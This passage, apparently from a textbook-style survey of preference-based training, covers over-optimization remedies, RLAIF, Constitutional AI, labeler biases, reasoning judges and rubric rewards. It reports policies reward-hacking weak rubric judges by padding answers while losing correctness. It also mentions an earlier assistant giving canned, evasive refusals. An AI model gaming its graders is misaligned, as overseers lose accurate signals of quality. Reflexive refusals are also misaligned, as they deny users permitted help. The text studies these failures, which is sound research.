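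Nguyen and colleagues used an example with four possible outputs to compare how DPO's built-in restraint and a true KL penalty push the policy. At low values of $\beta$, the two could push in opposite directions, but with reweighting they stayed closely aligned. In experiments with language models, the method helped most when $\beta$ was low. But because reweighting adds no new labels, it can't tell the policy much about outputs that appear in no pair. If the policy drifts to such outputs, the rated pairs lose most of their weight and can do little to correct the drift.

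The method also assumes that the reference policy wrote the rated outputs. Public datasets often contain answers from many models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that doesn't need these probabilities. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains one policy on each with a variant of DPO, and gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it.

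| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 50% | 81% |
| B | 10% | 43% | 10% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The full method first corrects for differences in the policies' zero points. Rescaling every possible text is impossible, so PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value any policy gives that answer, divided by the value from the policy that produced it. In this example, it needs 1.6 draws per answer on average. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree more, and for most experiments Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that works token by token.

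PEPO provably needs coverage only of the policy it is meant to match, though the proof applies only to finite lists of prompts and answers. In tests with language models, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's leveled off. PEPO's win rate peaked at 76.1% for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods.

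Splitting the data into two or three subsets was enough. With more subsets, the 7-billion-parameter models got worse because each policy had fewer comparisons to learn from. PEPO produces several policies and a sampling rule instead of one trained model, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last stage of training.

### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

In January 2026, Huang, Xia and colleagues, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, proposed updating the reward model throughout training without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model both the text and the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers the policy's last layer computes as it processes that text. A small added module combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the text, and the hidden states' influence grows over the run.

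After each policy update, R2M also updates this module and the final scoring layer, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. It trains them on pairs of outputs it has just scored, treating the highest-scoring output for each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 30.2% to 38.2%, and the answers became slightly shorter. The reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. With a smaller policy, the win rate on Reddit summaries rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The hidden states seem to carry useful information, because the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 26.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave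 31.8%. R2M required little extra computation.

The reward model now learns from its own scores of the policy's outputs, which risks reinforcing its errors. If it overrates a flawed answer, that answer becomes the preferred one in a training pair. In the Atari experiments, fresh human labels corrected such errors, but R2M has no equivalent correction. Training also favors outputs whose hidden states score well, whatever the text is like, which gives the policy a second way to get a high score.

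Huang and colleagues report that R2M let the policy move farther from its reference without overoptimizing. Their evidence is mainly win rates from AI judges and accuracy on existing comparisons. A stronger test would have people judge the outputs that R2M scores highest late in training, where a self-reinforcing error would show up.

### Choosing where to stop

Training still has to stop at some point with all of these methods, and the learned reward can't show when. The loss on held-out comparisons is also a poor guide for DPO. Barla and colleagues found that the version of the policy with the lowest loss was not the best one available.

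A developer can instead hold back some of the comparisons, train a second reward model on them and use it only for monitoring. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that the two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its reference. Holding back comparisons leaves fewer labels for training the first reward model.

The second model should also have different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models overrated outputs selected by another reward model with the same pretraining. When they prompted a separate language model to judge the outputs, it detected a decline that even a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons partly missed.

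Growing disagreement among the reward models is another warning sign. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with clean labels, the variance among the five models' scores nearly tripled when the policy trained on their mean. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. A policy penalized for disagreement learns to avoid it, so a developer who wants to use disagreement as an alarm should keep at least some of the models out of the reward. Neither study established how much disagreement should end a run.

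Simple counts would have revealed the errors that all of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared, even though disagreement among the models would not have. The surge in lists and the doubling in length are easy to see when the policy's outputs are compared with those that people rated, but this method catches only the features someone thought to count.

If the signs conflict, stopping early is safer. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning measures a policy's distance as the square root of its KL divergence. When that distance is $x$ times the distance at the peak, the policy achieves a share $x(1-\ln x)$ of the maximum gain, whatever the values of the formula's two constants.

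| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping at a quarter of the best divergence loses 15% of the gain, while continuing to four times that divergence loses 39%. The exact percentages may not hold for human judgments. A developer who saves copies of the policy throughout the run can train past the first warning sign and still go back to a version saved before it.

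## Letting an AI model write the preference labels

A developer who has run out of human labels can have a language model compare the outputs instead. The reward model and the training run work as before. People in the field call this *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

### From a prompt to a soft label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure for comparing summaries. The prompt contains instructions, the original text and two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and it ends where the labeling model should give the number of the preferred summary. The developer takes the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to 100%.

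Language models often favor an answer because of its place in the prompt, so the developer runs the prompt again with the summaries swapped and averages the results. If the labeler gives summary A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 70% for A.

This is a *soft label*. With $q$ as the label's probability for A, the reward model trains on the loss

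$$\mathcal{L} = -q\,\ln\sigma\big(r_A-r_B\big) - (1-q)\,\ln\sigma\big(r_B-r_A\big),$$

which is lowest when the reward model's own prediction equals $q$. A 70% label pulls the score gap toward ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whereas a single yes-or-no verdict has no such resting point. The 70% is the labeler's confidence, however, and may differ from the share of people who would choose A.

Small changes to the prompt can affect how often an AI labeler agrees with people. On summaries, Lee and colleagues' labeler agreed with people 76.1% of the time with short instructions and 78.0% when it had detailed instructions and wrote out its reasoning first. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions, without the reasoning, lowered agreement to 69.8%.

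The process still uses human judgment. People write the labeler's instructions, and the labeler was trained on human text and often on earlier human feedback. People can also check the finished policy, as they did in both of the early studies below.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced the approach in December 2022 in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The company had trained its previous assistant on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. That assistant often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain its refusals. They replaced the human harmlessness labels with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution.

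The first stage produces better answers for a model to imitate. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts meant to draw out harmful advice, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The developers have the model criticize its answer using a randomly drawn principle and then rewrite it, and they repeat this process until it has been done four times. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate, and skipping them made little difference in large models.

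In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a *feedback model* chooses between them according to one of the principles. One principle is to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the labels.

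Soft labels worked much better than yes-or-no labels. But when the feedback model reasoned before answering, the reasoning settled on one answer, so the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap between two responses' scores to at most about 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to write more extreme responses.

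Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human harmlessness labels. But the test favored the AI labels, because its crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, and the people who wrote the older human labels did not. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can change a policy's behavior by rewriting a few sentences, but not that a model judges harm better than people who have the same instructions.

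Too much training led to overoptimization here as well. Some policies became overly harsh, or told most users who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for." Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### The same pairs with human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more directly. They took existing sets of human comparisons and had the company's PaLM 2 Large language model label the same pairs. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a small policy. People judged the policies' outputs.

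| Test | Starting policy | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting policy | – | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting policy | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The policy trained on human labels and the one trained on AI labels showed no statistically significant difference on summaries or helpful dialogue. When their summaries were compared directly, each policy won half the time.

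Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They assumed GPT-4's 2023 prices and two runs per pair for the AI label, and left the cost of training annotators out of the human one.

Lee and colleagues compared the labeler's 78% agreement with people to the 73% to 77% agreement among people, but the 78% overstates how well the labeler agreed with people because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident. Agreement with people also did not reliably predict how good the final policy would be. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted new human verdicts less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%), yet the policies trained with the two reward models did equally well. A simpler labeling prompt gave a more accurate reward model (77.9%) but a worse policy, which won only 41% of its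 comparisons with the policy from the detailed prompt.

A variant called *direct RLAIF* uses no reward model. The labeler rates each new output from 1 to 10, and the developer averages the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeler gives each one. If the labeler gives a 20% probability to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the average is 7.1. The developer then rescales this number to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. With a small labeler, the method beat the starting policy on 74% of summaries, compared with 68% when a reward model was first trained on the same labeler's verdicts.

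Direct scores can't go out of date as the policy changes, because the labeler scores the policy's current outputs. However, the developer has to run the labeler on every output during training. The policy can also exploit the labeler's errors, which fresh scores from the same labeler don't correct.

### How recent recipes mix the two

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook cited earlier, that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much of the preference data for their latest models comes from people. As of 2026, he adds, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He describes a smaller contract for human labels as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with much of the early data thrown out. Many new teams therefore use AI labels or ready-made reward models.

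The open recipes rely heavily on AI labels. For Tülu 3, a predecessor of Olmo 3's recipe, GPT-4o rated answers from 22 models, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). For half of Olmo 3's pairs, a GPT model chose a better and a worse answer from those written by a pool of 23 open models. *Olmo 3* reports that a first attempt to improve older data, by using better models to write the answers, brought no gain. Results improved when the judge picked pairs with a large difference in quality. Adding pairs labeled only by model size helped further, because the two kinds of pairs improved different skills.

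A capable judge may matter less than this contrast. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a version of an existing recipe loses little performance even though no model above 3 billion parameters writes or judges the answers.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets still come from human annotators, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* used people to verify labels. Its annotators could consult search engines and leading language models. They started with the objective and less controversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. AI models therefore influenced even the human labels, and the data underrepresent questions people disagree on.

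In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They estimated $1.30 for a human comparison and one to two cents for a synthetic one. The synthetic price covers writing the prompt and both answers and having a 32-billion-parameter model judge them 32 times. That comes to about three hundredths of a cent per verdict on the helpfulness pairs. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on budgets of $100 and up.

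With synthetic data, the models made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped improving or got slightly worse. A thousand dollars bought 769 human comparisons, too few to help much. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 human comparisons, the best helpfulness results from human data beat the best from synthetic data in two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources didn't help either. One model's summaries won between 52% and 56% of comparisons when it was trained on mixed data, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

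The two conditions differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so this result doesn't show that AI verdicts are better than human ones. An AI judge did the final scoring and may favor the same kinds of answers as the AI labeler, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The human datasets also varied in quality. One consisted of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments, and models trained on it scored lower than they had before that training.

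### What sways a prompted labeler

Details of the prompt, such as the order of the two summaries, can change a prompted labeler's choice. When Lee and colleagues swapped the summaries, the largest labeler chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, which means it picked a different summary each time. The smallest labeler did this on 56% of pairs. In these cases, the largest labeler usually favored the first position, while the smaller ones usually favored the second.

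Averaging over both orders makes this bias much less harmful, but it weakens the labels. Suppose A should lead by 1 point, and the labeler adds 2 points to whichever answer comes first. It then prefers A with probability 95% when A comes first and 27% when A comes second. The average is 61%, so A still wins, but its lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.45.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for biases toward features of the answers themselves, such as their length. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested for these by having a language model change an answer without improving it, for example by making it longer or adding an invented book citation, and checking whether the judge changed its verdict. It catalogued 12 biases, including a tendency to favor longer answers and answers the judge itself had written, and found that even advanced models remained significantly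 biased on some tasks. If the labeler and the policy come from the same model family, the labeler's preference for its own writing could reward the policy for sounding like the labeler. *Olmo 3* reports that its preference data favored longer answers before filtering. In at least a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the two answers differed in length by 538 tokens or more.

Examples in the prompt can also shift the verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, November 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. The paper kept the answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. The table gives the judge's acceptance rates for 200 answers from each of two datasets, next to the rate from human annotators.

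| Examples in the prompt | First dataset (people: 56.5%) | Second dataset (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two accepted, two rejected | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Examples skewed toward acceptance raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rate, but examples skewed toward rejection did not lower it. On the first dataset, the judge with mostly accepting examples approved 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected (76%). With balanced examples, it approved 33 or 40 of them. A judge given mostly accepting examples would therefore lose much of its ability to tell good answers from bad when used as a reward.

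Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward acceptance, so accepting examples add to that lean while rejecting ones must first overcome it, but they didn't measure this directly. The finding also rests on one small judge and one set of examples for each skew, and they didn't test comparisons between two answers. Still, the remedy takes little effort. They recommend balancing the examples, averaging over at least four random draws of them, and checking the judge against people on each new task.

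### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

If an AI labeler is right on most pairs, people's time is best spent on the pairs it gets wrong. But the developer has to find those pairs without knowing the correct labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to do this.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the labels. They then ranked the training pairs by score gap, which is the labeled winner's score minus the labeled loser's. A large positive gap indicates the label fits the pattern of the other labels. A gap near zero means the reward model scores the two responses about equally, and a negative gap means its scores contradict the label. Plotted in order, the gaps form a curve with two sharp bends, which the researchers call the elbow and the knee.

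Suppose the elbow is at a gap of 2.5 and the knee at 0.4. The method treats the pairs as follows:

- Above 2.5, the AI label stands.
- Below −2.5, the method reverses the label without asking anyone, because the reward model contradicts it as strongly as it supports the trusted ones.
- People judge pairs between −2.5 and 0.4, starting from the bottom, until the round's budget runs out.
- Pairs between 0.4 and 2.5 keep their AI labels, but the next reward model trains on only some of them, because many labels near the knee are wrong.

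The new reward model trains on the AI labels that passed the filter and on the human labels, which are each repeated several times so that the AI labels don't outweigh them. The process then repeats. Xu and colleagues ran it on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the full dataset.

Human labels for 6% of all pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% on Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, and 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0% on Reddit summaries. People labeled pairs only from the selected quarter of the data, and judged about 25% of the pairs in it. The same number of human labels on random pairs helped far less. An AI judge preferred policies trained on the chatbot data to the starting model 49.2% of the time with AI labels alone, 52.5% with random human labels added, 58.1% with targeted human labels added, and 55.7% with human labels on every pair.

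These accuracies are surprisingly high. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement between people on the helpfulness part of the chatbot data. At that rate of agreement, a model can match one person's verdicts on at most about 75% of pairs, yet Lee and colleagues' reward model reached 76.0%. The labels that Xu and colleagues treated as correct were therefore probably much more consistent than the ones a developer would buy. With ordinary labels, some of the targeted verdicts would be wrong, and repeating them would multiply the mistakes.

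The method also looks for labels that disagree with the rest, so it can miss an error the labeler makes consistently. If GPT-4o always favored the longer answer, the reward model would learn to do the same, and those labels would have large gaps and count as trustworthy. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the trusted labels, under 0.1% of the data, but this check is meant to catch gross misunderstandings of the task.

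Other methods divide the work differently. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, which predicts how well reward models would perform if trained on various mixtures of human and AI labels, then chooses the best mixture. Its developers tested it on reward models and best-of-n but not on trained policies. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a prompted model sends questions to an AI assistant by default, because the assistant outperforms non-expert raters on most items, and sends people only a few kinds of question that they answer better. *JABER* (2026) addresses biases that human and AI annotators share. It chooses the further check on an existing label that would most reduce the expected loss.

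### Consistency against blind spots

One argument for AI labels is that they are consistent. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data, 91.9% of the AI judge's repeated votes matched its majority verdict on the same pair. AI labels are also cheap enough to collect on the policy's latest outputs throughout training, and fresh labels help most on those outputs. Bai and colleagues add that people can read 16 principles but can't take in what tens of thousands of human labels have in common. Using AI labelers also spares people from reading abusive text.

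Critics reply that a consistent labeler can make the same mistake every time. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge matched the human verdict on 68% of about 155,000 chatbot comparisons. People often agree with each other at about the same rate. But the mistakes and personal tastes of many raters partly cancel out, while a single labeler's tastes affect every label.

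*How Language Models Learn Taste* found signs of this in choices almost unrelated to the training data. After DPO on pairs that GPT-4o had rated, Tülu 3's choice of brands moved 8 percentage points toward GPT-4o's, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. The size of the shift is uncertain because the researchers had to query a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. They also searched 260,000 of Olmo 3's pairs and found almost no mention of the brands its models picked, so a developer who inspected the labels for this bias would have found little to remove.

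AI labels are also less reliable on specialized tasks. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that several models, comparing pairs of AI tutors' responses to pupils' math mistakes, matched human preferences on only 58% to 66% of 337 pairs, too few for large-scale labeling. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment. A small sample of human labels can show where AI labels are unreliable and help correct some estimates statistically. Written rubrics can make a judge's criteria more specific, but both methods still need people who know the subject.

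Part of the dispute is about what human labels are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgments to more cases, provide independent evidence about some fact, or decide how a system should behave, with the authority of representatives of the public. An AI labeler that follows written principles fits the first role well. In the second role, its labels are as useful as they are accurate, and a developer can test their accuracy. It has no claim to the third role, because it doesn't represent the public even if its labels closely match survey results.

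The 16 principles in Constitutional AI show how little human input can remain. Bai and colleagues chose them ad hoc for research and wrote that a larger group of stakeholders should develop such principles in future. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly observed. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to its role. A developer could then let a model judge whether a summary is clear, but ask the people affected how an assistant should handle a contested moral question.

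## Judges that reason, rubrics, and small classifiers distilled from them

When AI models act as judges, a developer has to choose how much computation to use for each verdict. A judge can write an analysis before it answers, or answer many times, which takes more computation and may give a better verdict. To use less, the developer can train a small model to reproduce a large judge's verdicts.

### Judges that write before they score

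An ordinary reward model gives an output the same score every time, so running it again doesn't help. A generative reward model, like the one NVIDIA built from Nemotron 3 Ultra, writes an assessment that includes the score, which the developer then extracts. The model can list an answer's faults or rework a calculation before deciding, and a second run may produce a different analysis and score.

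Developers train such a judge by reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. The judge writes an analysis and a verdict on an item whose correct verdict is known. A program then checks only the verdict and rewards the judge if it is correct.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used this method to build DeepSeek-GRM from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each question, the judge writes the principles a good response should meet, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. It first learned to imitate assessments in which a larger DeepSeek model had reached the right verdict. In the second stage, on 237,000 items, it received a reward of +1 when it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. The two stages took 35 hours on 128 A100 graphics processors.

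The known verdicts came from preference datasets, including NVIDIA's human comparisons, and from math problems with known answers, so people supplied their judgments once, before training.

Liu and colleagues combined verdicts from separate runs by adding up their scores. They also trained a second model to predict which verdicts were correct, and counted only the half it rated highest.

| Verdicts per item | Average accuracy, all verdicts | Average accuracy, better half only |
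|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The averages cover four sets of test items. Pooling helped less than it appears to in the table, because a single run without random sampling already scored 69.9%. Pooling 32 verdicts scored 1.1 points higher than that run, or 2.9 points higher with the filter.

Pooling a judge's verdicts, like pooling human labels, removes only the errors that vary from one verdict to the next. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time on each of 65 items and 40% of the time on each of another 35. One verdict per item gives 53% accuracy. The majority of 31 verdicts is right about 87% of the time on the first group but only 13% on the second, which gives 61% overall. Pooling more verdicts can't raise accuracy above 65%.

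Writing an analysis didn't make the judge better at everything. Liu and colleagues also built an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model from the same Gemma model. It did better than DeepSeek-GRM's single verdicts on human preferences (68.3% against 64.7%) and on responses with checkable answers (66.7% against 59.8%), but much worse on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness (57.9% against 69.0%).

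### A judge trained without human preferences

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) trained judges on 22,000 pairs of answers that no person had compared. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer was labeled worse. For 5,000 math problems, the answer labeled worse had the wrong result. The judge earned a reward for picking the other answer.

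The 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on responses with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs that users of a public chatbot site had compared. The invented pairs seem to have taught the larger model to catch mistakes, but almost nothing new about what people like. The 8-billion-parameter judge started lower and improved on both.

Even after training on both orders, the smaller judge reversed its verdict on 37% of the checkable pairs when the researchers swapped the two answers. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders cut this to 29%. A version that scores one answer at a time avoids the problem but often gives both answers the same score. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per answer, ties became rarer, and the larger version's overall accuracy rose from 57.8% to 70.0%.

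These analyses take 300 or 400 tokens per answer, whereas an ordinary reward model generates none. In the hypothetical training run with 5 million outputs, judging each output once would take about 1.75 billion tokens, and judging each 32 times would take 56 billion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are slow, which limits their use in large reinforcement learning runs, though running eight verdicts in parallel adds little delay.

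### Evidence that more thinking can't supply

DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on checkable responses was 59.8% with one verdict and 60.4% with 32. When Liu and colleagues gave it the correct answer to compare with, accuracy rose to 91.6%.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found a similar pattern with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. The judges looked for statements that a source text did not support. They scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. In one case, an assistant claimed that its retrieved passages gave no cost for adding a second floor to a house. The judge found no fault with this careful-sounding answer until it saw the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot.

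With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Extra material could also mislead it. On news summaries, giving the judge the article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary undid most of that gain.

A model's answers can get worse when it revises them using reports from a judge that has not seen the instructions. In one experiment, this reduced the share of constraints satisfied from 84% to 70%, while simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%.

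An *agentic judge* looks for evidence it wasn't given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the judge chooses a check, runs it, records the result, and then either chooses another check or gives its verdict. The judge might execute a code patch, open a file that another AI agent reports having changed, or look up a drug dose in current prescribing information. A judge that reads only the agent's log can't tell whether the file changed.

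You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly measure preferences between responses, which may need no outside evidence, so they are a weak test of whether a judge finds the right evidence. Each check also adds cost and delay. A tool can show whether code runs, but someone still has to decide what else makes an answer good.

### Writing the criteria down

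A rubric lists criteria, and a judge checks an answer against each one. DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) and OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) were early versions that used written rules in training for particular areas such as safety. People wrote these rules by hand and kept them fixed throughout. Liu and colleagues consider such rules too limited and inflexible for general use.

Newer methods use a separate rubric for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and mark each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The judge returns $c_j = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $w_j$ as the criterion's weight, the reward is

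$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever. A baby that young needs to see a doctor urgently. The table applies Gunjal and colleagues' weights to an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take a reliable temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
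| Lists warning signs | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Gives advice on feeding | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **37%** | **63%** |

Answer B wins even though it leaves out the one thing the parent needed to hear. Raising the first weight above 1.7 would reverse the ranking, but someone would have to foresee the problem for every prompt.

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall score, weighing the criteria itself. This worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

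| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A model could thus write rubrics about as useful as the physicians' if it had a good answer to work from. The expert knowledge may then come from whoever wrote that answer, though in some datasets a stronger model wrote it. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so this test can't show whether the policy has merely learned to satisfy rubrics.

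### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by training policies on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge applying the rubrics. Three leading models from different companies then checked the results.

The policies exploited the weak judge. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the policy had newly received credit for. In medicine, the share of these new credits that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end with the weak judge. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two parts.

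A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the three checking models used the rubrics, they preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance explains the result, but they did not test that explanation by changing the rubrics.

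*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured both coverage, the usual rubric score, and appropriateness, a score on physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training. These criteria include whether the answer states an urgent referral clearly.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
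|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that void them | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Editing the untrained model's answers revealed the reward's weakness before training. Adding a mention of a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

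Grouping criteria changes how much the policy can gain by meeting one more of them. In the fever example, suppose urgent care and warning signs form one group, and the other two criteria form a second. Answer B then scores 37%, and adding the advice to get urgent care would earn it another 63 points, compared with 37 without grouping. Answer A scores nothing until it also lists the warning signs, so the better answer can still lose.

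Changing how the verdicts were combined recovered at most about 40% of the lost appropriateness, even when the criteria were also rewritten. The best method still left the model 17 points below where it started, partly because the model was still rewarded for adding material to satisfy another group. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit important faults, could account for some of the remaining loss.

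Both papers rely on AI judges to show the decline, and those judges can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and strongly preferred the trained one for writing tasks. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The damage therefore depends on the subject, and establishing whether there was any in science would require human readers.

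Other proposed remedies change how training uses the rubric. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality fell as the total score rose, and compared answers with one another on each aspect separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random set of criteria at each training step. It also describes a warning system in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

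In their experiments, Gunjal, Mahmoud and their colleagues kept the rubrics fixed throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend trying rubrics that change during training, because fixed rubrics can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes.

### Teaching a small model the large judge's verdicts

In distillation, a large judge (the *teacher*) labels many examples, and a smaller model (the *student*) trains to predict those labels. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used GPT-4 as the teacher. The researchers collected 105,000 tasks with two answers to each, and most of the answers came from 11 open models. GPT-4 scored both answers and gave reasons. The researchers then trained students of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of the tasks and kept the other 5,000 for testing.

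The smallest student judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 processors. At that speed, 5 million pairs would take 50 hours. The student outputs its scores first and its reasons only on request, which avoids generating most of the text.

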